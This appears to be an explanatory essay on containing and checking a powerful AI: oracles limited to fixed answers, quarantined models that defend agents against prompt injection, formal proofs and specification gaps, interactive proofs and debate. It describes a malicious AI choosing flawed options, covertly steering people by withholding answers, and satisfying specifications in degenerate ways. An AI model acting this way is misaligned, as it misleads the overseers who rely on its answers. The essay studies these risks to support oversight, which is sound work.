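Suppose a laboratory wants a drug for a disease. If it asks an AI to design one, the AI can return any molecule, a way to make it and pages of explanation. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, so naming one takes about 200 bits. The laboratory could instead list ten compounds that its chemists have already studied and ask which is the most promising. That answer carries about 3.3 bits, or 3.5 if the list also includes "none of these", which it should.

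The chemists know how to make all ten compounds and have data on how toxic they are. The AI can't introduce a molecule with unknown dangers, hide a flaw in the manufacturing process or argue for skipping a trial. The laboratory can also test the recommended compound alongside a randomly chosen one, as in the research projects example. The compound the AI picks still has to go through the usual trials.

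The laboratory gives up the chance of finding something new. The best molecule is probably not among the ten, and the AI can't propose a better one even if it has identified one. It also can't explain its choice or warn that the compound reacts badly with a common medicine. The value of the answer is limited too, because the laboratory could test all ten. If each test costs $50,000, a perfect answer saves at most nine tests, or $450,000. That is useful, but far less than people hope to get from a superintelligent AI.

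A short list doesn't guarantee a safe choice either. Suppose each of ten compounds has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw that the chemists missed. A random choice then has a 2% chance of being flawed. But a malicious AI that can recognise the flaws will pick a flawed compound whenever there is one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 100 compounds, it would be about 87%. The chemists therefore need to be confident in even the worst compound on the list, not just the average one.

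The AI might not have to lie. The laboratory asked only which compound was most effective against the disease, and a flawed compound could be the correct answer. Asking for a fuel-efficient bulldozer and forgetting to mention rear visibility is the same error.

### How small answers add up

People can also undo the restriction themselves. A chemist disappointed with the ten compounds might ask the AI yes-or-no questions about the ideal molecule, starting with whether it contains nitrogen. About 200 well-chosen questions would single out one molecule from 10⁶⁰. Each "yes" or "no" would be harmless by itself, but together the answers would describe a molecule designed by the AI, with all the dangers that the list was supposed to exclude.

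Operators therefore need to limit the total information an AI gives about a subject, as well as the size of each answer. This is hard because several people may be asking about the same project, and each follow-up question seems reasonable to the person asking it. Resetting the AI between questions doesn't help, because the chemist, not the AI, assembles the design.

A limit on any one project won't prevent slower effects. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle limited to three answers could still push human development in a particular direction. If thousands of laboratories asked which lines of research would succeed, the answers could redirect a whole field even if none were false.

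### Fixed answers in current AI agents

Developers of AI agents already use narrow answers, mainly to protect the agents from text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, a web page or bug report contains instructions that the AI mistakes for its user's. One defence uses two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't act, and it can pass only answers in a permitted format to a second model, which acts but never sees the text. Because the recipient is another AI, these systems are evidence of how useful narrow answers are, but not of how well people handle them.

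*L3M* (2026) describes a version with almost the same three answers as the early oracle proposal. A quarantined model reads a bug report and answers one question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in a particular part of the software. A small program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats a failure, a delay or any other reply as "unclear". A malicious report can take over the model that reads it, but can only change which of the three words comes out.

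In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) measured how much such limits reduce agents' performance. They allowed only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, and compared agents with and without the limits on three kinds of task.

| Task | Success without limits | Success with limits | Attacks that succeeded without limits |
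|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product online | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixing a software bug | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

With the limits in place, none of the attacks succeeded. The restricted agents did as well as the unrestricted ones at shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots can convey most of the relevant information. In the shopping task, for example, the quarantined model gave each customer review one score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product and another for how relevant it was.

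The restriction reduced performance much more in bug fixing. The agent that wrote the repair was given the type of bug and the lines of code to look at, but it couldn't read the user's description of the problem. It fixed 81 of 180 bugs instead of 123, a loss of about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in real bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to get the format for this task right, which supports the objection that the method depends heavily on whoever writes the list of permitted answers.

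A permitted answer can still be misleading. The quarantined model might give a terrible product ten out of ten, or point to the wrong lines of code, and the attack figures don't count this as a successful attack. Using a product's median score reduces the influence of one dishonest review, but a hundred could still shift it. Numeric answers also need a limited range, because a long enough number can encode any text. Scores from 0 to 10 avoid this, and Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

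*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide from a web-browsing agent every part of a page that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments. The agent can ask a quarantined model any question about a hidden part, but it must specify the type of answer, such as a date or one of several options. On ten websites built for the test, three leading models completed as many tasks as they did with full access to the pages. The typical cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high, although about 15% of tasks became cheaper because the agent had less clutter to process.

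The tasks were fairly simple, such as finding the amount of a payment, so the results don't contradict the loss in bug fixing. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If a site's owner forgets to mark the comments as untrusted, the agent will read them like any other part of the page. Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 labelling rules were enough for each of three large websites, which is manageable, but somebody has to keep the rules up to date as the site changes.

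Some designs allow more than a choice from a fixed list. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that reads untrusted material can send limited hints to a second agent, which carries out the sensitive actions. Longer hints can convey more of the material, such as the content of a bug report, but they leave more room for an attack.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested their method on tasks in GitLab, a platform for software projects, where it made the agents slightly less useful. The agents regained that usefulness when they could request free text after declaring a task unsolvable, provided that the user approved the text first. On the hardest tasks, a person must therefore once again review words that an attacker may have written. The recovered success rate shows that the text was useful, but it doesn't measure how often a busy user would approve malicious text.

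## Answers that a machine can check

Operators can let the AI write freely and have a small program check the result instead of a human reviewer. The program can't be persuaded and doesn't get tired, but it can only check claims that somebody has stated with complete precision.

A specification states what a correct answer must satisfy. A formal proof establishes a claim in steps that each apply one of a fixed set of rules, so a computer can check every step without any information about the subject. A program that does this is called a proof checker, and the simplest ones have only a few hundred lines of code. Much recent work uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

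The strictest arrangement works as follows:

1. People write a claim in the formal language, such as that the bulldozer's steering software never asks for an angle above 40 degrees.
2. The AI writes a proof inside the containment.
3. The proof checker, also inside, tests every step.
4. One bit leaves the containment, either "accepted" or "not accepted", and the system deletes the proof.

If the proof checker and its rules are sound, the AI can't get a false claim accepted, whereas an oracle with a fixed list of answers can still pick a wrong one. The AI can only withhold a proof that it could have supplied. Over a hundred provable claims, these choices could carry a hundred bits of information and steer what people ask next. Operators can prevent the steering by fixing all the questions in advance, but then they can't follow up on a surprising result.

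### When people need more than a yes

The same arrangement works for any problem in the class NP. These are yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. If the question is whether a truck can visit 60 building sites within 500 kilometres, the certificate is a route, and the checker only has to confirm the stops and add up the distances.

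A firm that gets the answer "yes" knows that such a route exists but not what it is. If the system releases the route, the AI chooses which one people see. With ten million acceptable routes, that choice can carry about 23 bits of information. The operators could remove the choice by requiring the shortest route, with ties broken alphabetically. But the checker would then have to confirm that no better route exists, and nobody knows a quick way to do that in general.

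They could also build the route from a chain of questions, such as whether any acceptable route starts at the quarry. The checker can use a certificate to confirm a "yes". If no certificate arrives, there may be no such route, or the AI may be withholding the certificate.

Programs and designs leave the AI even more choice, because the number of acceptable answers may be unlimited. The chemists who listed ten compounds had to be confident in the worst one on the list. Here the list is every program or design that meets the specification, and nobody can read all of it.

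### A sorting program that sorts nothing

Suppose the firm wants a program that puts a list of numbers in order. An engineer specifies that, for every input, each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. The AI returns a program that always outputs an empty list, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The checker correctly accepts the proof, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order.

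The table shows what happens as the engineer adds requirements. The input is 3, 1, 3, 2.

| The specification requires | Output that still passes |
|---|---|
| Ordered output | An empty list |
| Also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Also every number from the input at least once | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Also every number exactly as often as in the input | Only 1, 2, 3, 3 |

Even the last specification sets no limit on running time. A program that tries one arrangement after another until the list is in order would pass, though a list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 billion billion arrangements. The specification also allows the program to send the list to a stranger.

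When a machine checks the answers, people can make mistakes in writing the specification rather than in judging each answer. This is usually an improvement, because a specification is short, and colleagues can review it before the AI produces anything and test it with bad outputs it should reject. But a mistake in the specification affects every answer the checker accepts.

### How often people get the specification wrong

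Mathematics has the best data on specification errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then searched for mistakes and found errors in 11 of the 50 formal statements (22%), which the team confirmed and fixed before release. In seven other cases, the published theorem was itself false as written, mostly because it left out a trivial assumption.

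The sample has only 50 theorems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 36%. FormalConjectures, a much larger collection, contained 3,604 statements by early October 2026 and had merged 511 corrections, though several corrections may concern the same statement. By then one AI system had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 journal theorems, so writing a claim correctly may become a bigger obstacle than proving it.

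AI can also do the translation. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 mathematical papers into Lean and proved every statement it wrote. Four experts compared the results with the papers and judged 473 of 494 items faithful (95.7%). The other 21, about one per paper, had also passed Lean's check.

To check a formal statement, a person must also read the definitions it depends on. In one large project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 items, but a tool described in *LeanReviewBench* (2026) selected just 14 for people to compare with the intended meaning. Reviewers then have much less to check, provided the tool selects the right items. AI can also help with the comparison. In a system described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), a language model judges whether a formal statement matches the paper, while ordinary software checks the proof. The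 model can mislabel a statement, but it can't turn an unproved result into a proved one.

### Verified software written by AI

Programmers have long been able to prove that software meets a specification, but the work was so slow that few did it. Language models have made it much faster. In September 2025, a group that included the physicist Max Tegmark published a test with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf models produced programs with accepted proofs for 82% of the specifications in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In Dafny, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. These figures are a year old, and the models have improved since.

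Early in 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite a widely used compression library. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Kiran Gopinathan then tested the new library with many unusual inputs. He found no memory faults in the verified code, but found one fault in an unverified part that reads archives and another in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof was still valid, but a user might have assumed that it covered these parts too.

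Companies also use such proofs in products. According to Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (2026), Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Access rules suit this method because they are already precise. Miranda thinks people should check the question and leave the answer to the verifier.

### When a theorem counts as proved

Even when a program accepts a proof, people may still disagree about whether it proves the theorem. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, started a debate about this among Lean's users. He pointed out that Lean had no clear standard of correctness for cases where the author, perhaps an AI, might be trying to cheat. An author can change the theorem slightly or add an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. Participants also recalled past flaws in Lean and the tools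 around it that had let false proofs through.

Rute's remedy begins with a challenge file, in which a trusted person states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. A tool called Comparator can then test whether a submission proves that exact statement. The public leaderboard run by Lean now uses Comparator to verify submissions automatically. Elliot Glazer, another participant, also wanted to translate proofs into a second proof system. That would protect against a fault in one checker, but both would check the same statement, so neither would detect a mistake in it.

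Timothy Chow pointed out in the same debate that many people can examine the formal statement of a famous conjecture over several years. The average referee of a new paper, however, will struggle to tell whether the Lean version of a lemma matches the text, even if the author is honest. An operator's questions to a contained AI are more like the lemma, since each is probably new and only a few colleagues will ever read its specification.

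### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest trial so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results have Lean formalisations, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI warned that results without a formalisation could contain errors. OpenAI had released ten results in August, and said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

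Errors soon appeared in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. On 7 October, the company withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A proof checker rejects a step with the wrong sign, so trying to formalise the argument faithfully would have exposed the error.

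Mathematicians have confirmed much less than OpenAI has claimed. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families and recorded formal proofs of the headline result for 19. At that point, no manuscript in the release had been peer reviewed, and OpenAI's own catalogue of the formal proofs listed their review status as "unchecked". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

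*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI refereeing tool, found at least one nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof before OSVerify caught an error that broke it. This is a reason to prefer a proof checker to the opinion of another AI.

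The formal proofs have a different weakness, which is that their statements may not match the original problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that they did. At least one statement doesn't fully match its manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* describes a result about a two-dimensional object whose formal version doesn't require the object to be two-dimensional, an omission OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation.

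People may also accept a result without understanding it. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximate solutions computers can find efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was fairly sure of the result because it had a Lean certificate, but he thought no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

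### A correct proof that differs from the written one

Lean may also accept a proof that isn't the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot had to turn the argument into Lean code that would pass, so it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. Lean accepted the proof even though the argument in the prompt was wrong.

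Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean estimate needs five and is therefore weaker. In another part, the two versions use different bounds and methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

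Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. But an engineer who takes an intermediate estimate from the written version may be relying on something Lean never checked.

### Questioning a stronger prover

In the checks described so far, the AI hands over all its evidence at once. A verifier can check much harder claims if it can ask questions and choose them at random. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The prover, here the AI, may be far more powerful than the verifier and completely untrustworthy.

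Suppose a design costs f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, where the options x and y are each either 0 or 1. The four combinations cost 0, 2, 3 and 6, for a total of 11, but the AI claims that the total is 13.

The verifier first asks for the total as a formula in x alone. The correct formula is f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 5x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The AI needs values that add up to 13, so it sends 5x + 4, which passes the first check. Next, the verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7, and substitutes it for x. The AI's formula gives 39, but f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) is 38, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false straight-line formula could match the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers.

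With two options, the verifier could have added up the four costs itself. With 30 options there are more than a billion combinations, but the verifier only has to repeat the exchange once for each option and compute the formula once, at the end. As with random audits of an oracle's answers, the AI has to commit to an answer before it learns what the verifier will check.

Around 1990, computer scientists proved that such methods cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. This includes perfect play in many board games. The verifier's work stays small, but the prover's may be impractically large. The question must still be stated precisely, and here the verifier also needed a formula for the cost.

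### Debate between two AIs

For many questions, a person has to judge the answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs debate in front of the person judging. If one AI claims that a bulldozer's steering is safe, the other might reply that a valve will jam in cold weather. They argue over ever smaller points until they disagree about a single entry in a table, which the engineer judging the debate can look up.

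Debate rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle any problem in PSPACE. The proposal included a small experiment in which a program acted as the judge and had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. Because the judge was a program, the result isn't evidence about human reviewers.

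*How to Avoid Debate*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, points out that debate relies on two doubtful assumptions: that the two AIs are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. A weak opponent may miss a flaw, and both AIs may prefer the same false answer.

Debate can also fail when one debater is honest. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long that nobody could locate the error. Suppose an argument has 1,000 plausible steps, one of them faulty, and the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but not which step fails. If the judge has time to examine ten steps and the debater can only guess which to choose, the debater has a 1% chance of picking the faulty one. The honest debater can say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound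 argument of equal length.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version of AI debate in which the second AI estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Their guarantee holds only if tiny changes in those estimates don't change the final answer, and some long arguments will violate this condition.

### One prover and slightly unreliable people

*How to Avoid Debate* replaces the two debaters with one AI that the verifier questions. Its proofs are doubly efficient, which roughly means that the AI needs little more effort than the task takes and the verifier needs much less. Earlier single-prover methods didn't carry over to tasks that depend on an outside source of answers, such as human judgement or the web. The paper calls such a source an oracle, a term also used for a contained AI.

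It proves that checking is possible in two settings. In the first, the outside source has a strong mathematical structure, like the formula in the example with two options. The second, which fits people better, covers tasks whose result stays the same even if a small share of the outside answers are wrong.

Suppose an AI reports that most of 100,000 comments from drivers praise the bulldozer's steering, and a person's reading determines what each comment means. If 70% praise it, misreading 1% of the comments can't change the majority. But if the question is whether any comment describes a steering failure, a single misreading can change the answer, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Questions about rare dangers, which matter most for containment, will often depend on a single comment in this way.

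There is also little room for mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people left 61% of the silent defects unrepaired. Interactive proofs can reduce the number of judgements people have to make, but they don't make a hard judgement reliable.

### Can people prove that an AI is safe?

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only way to control AI that is much more capable than people. However clever the AI is, it can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem, so people can let it write the software and find the proof without understanding or trusting it. They also want hardware that refuses to run any program without a proof that it meets the required standards. If such hardware worked and the standards were right, programs could leave containment through the approved channel without a tired person having to review them.

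Critics accept the logic but doubt how widely it applies. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that nobody has a complete enough model of most physical systems, let alone of people. The proof about the steering software shows that the software never commands a turn of more than 40 degrees, but a rusted bolt or a faulty sensor could still let the wheels turn further. Social harms are even harder to cover with a proof, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Supporters of a related approach, called guaranteed safe AI, reply that a proof can give an upper limit on the probability of harm under a stated model instead of promising certainty. This helps if the model is good, and people have to judge whether it is.

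Miranda is more optimistic and thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be described mathematically. At the other extreme, Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with the containment theorem, a limit on general methods doesn't prevent people from settling the meaning of a particular sentence.

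The practical evidence supports the critics on broad questions. Mathematics has unusually precise definitions, but experts still made mistakes in 11 of 50 statements they had reviewed. They would probably do much worse at formally defining harm to society. Proofs can still be useful without covering everything. The construction firm could require a proof that its steering software never requests a dangerous angle, and then test the valves and sensors in a prototype.
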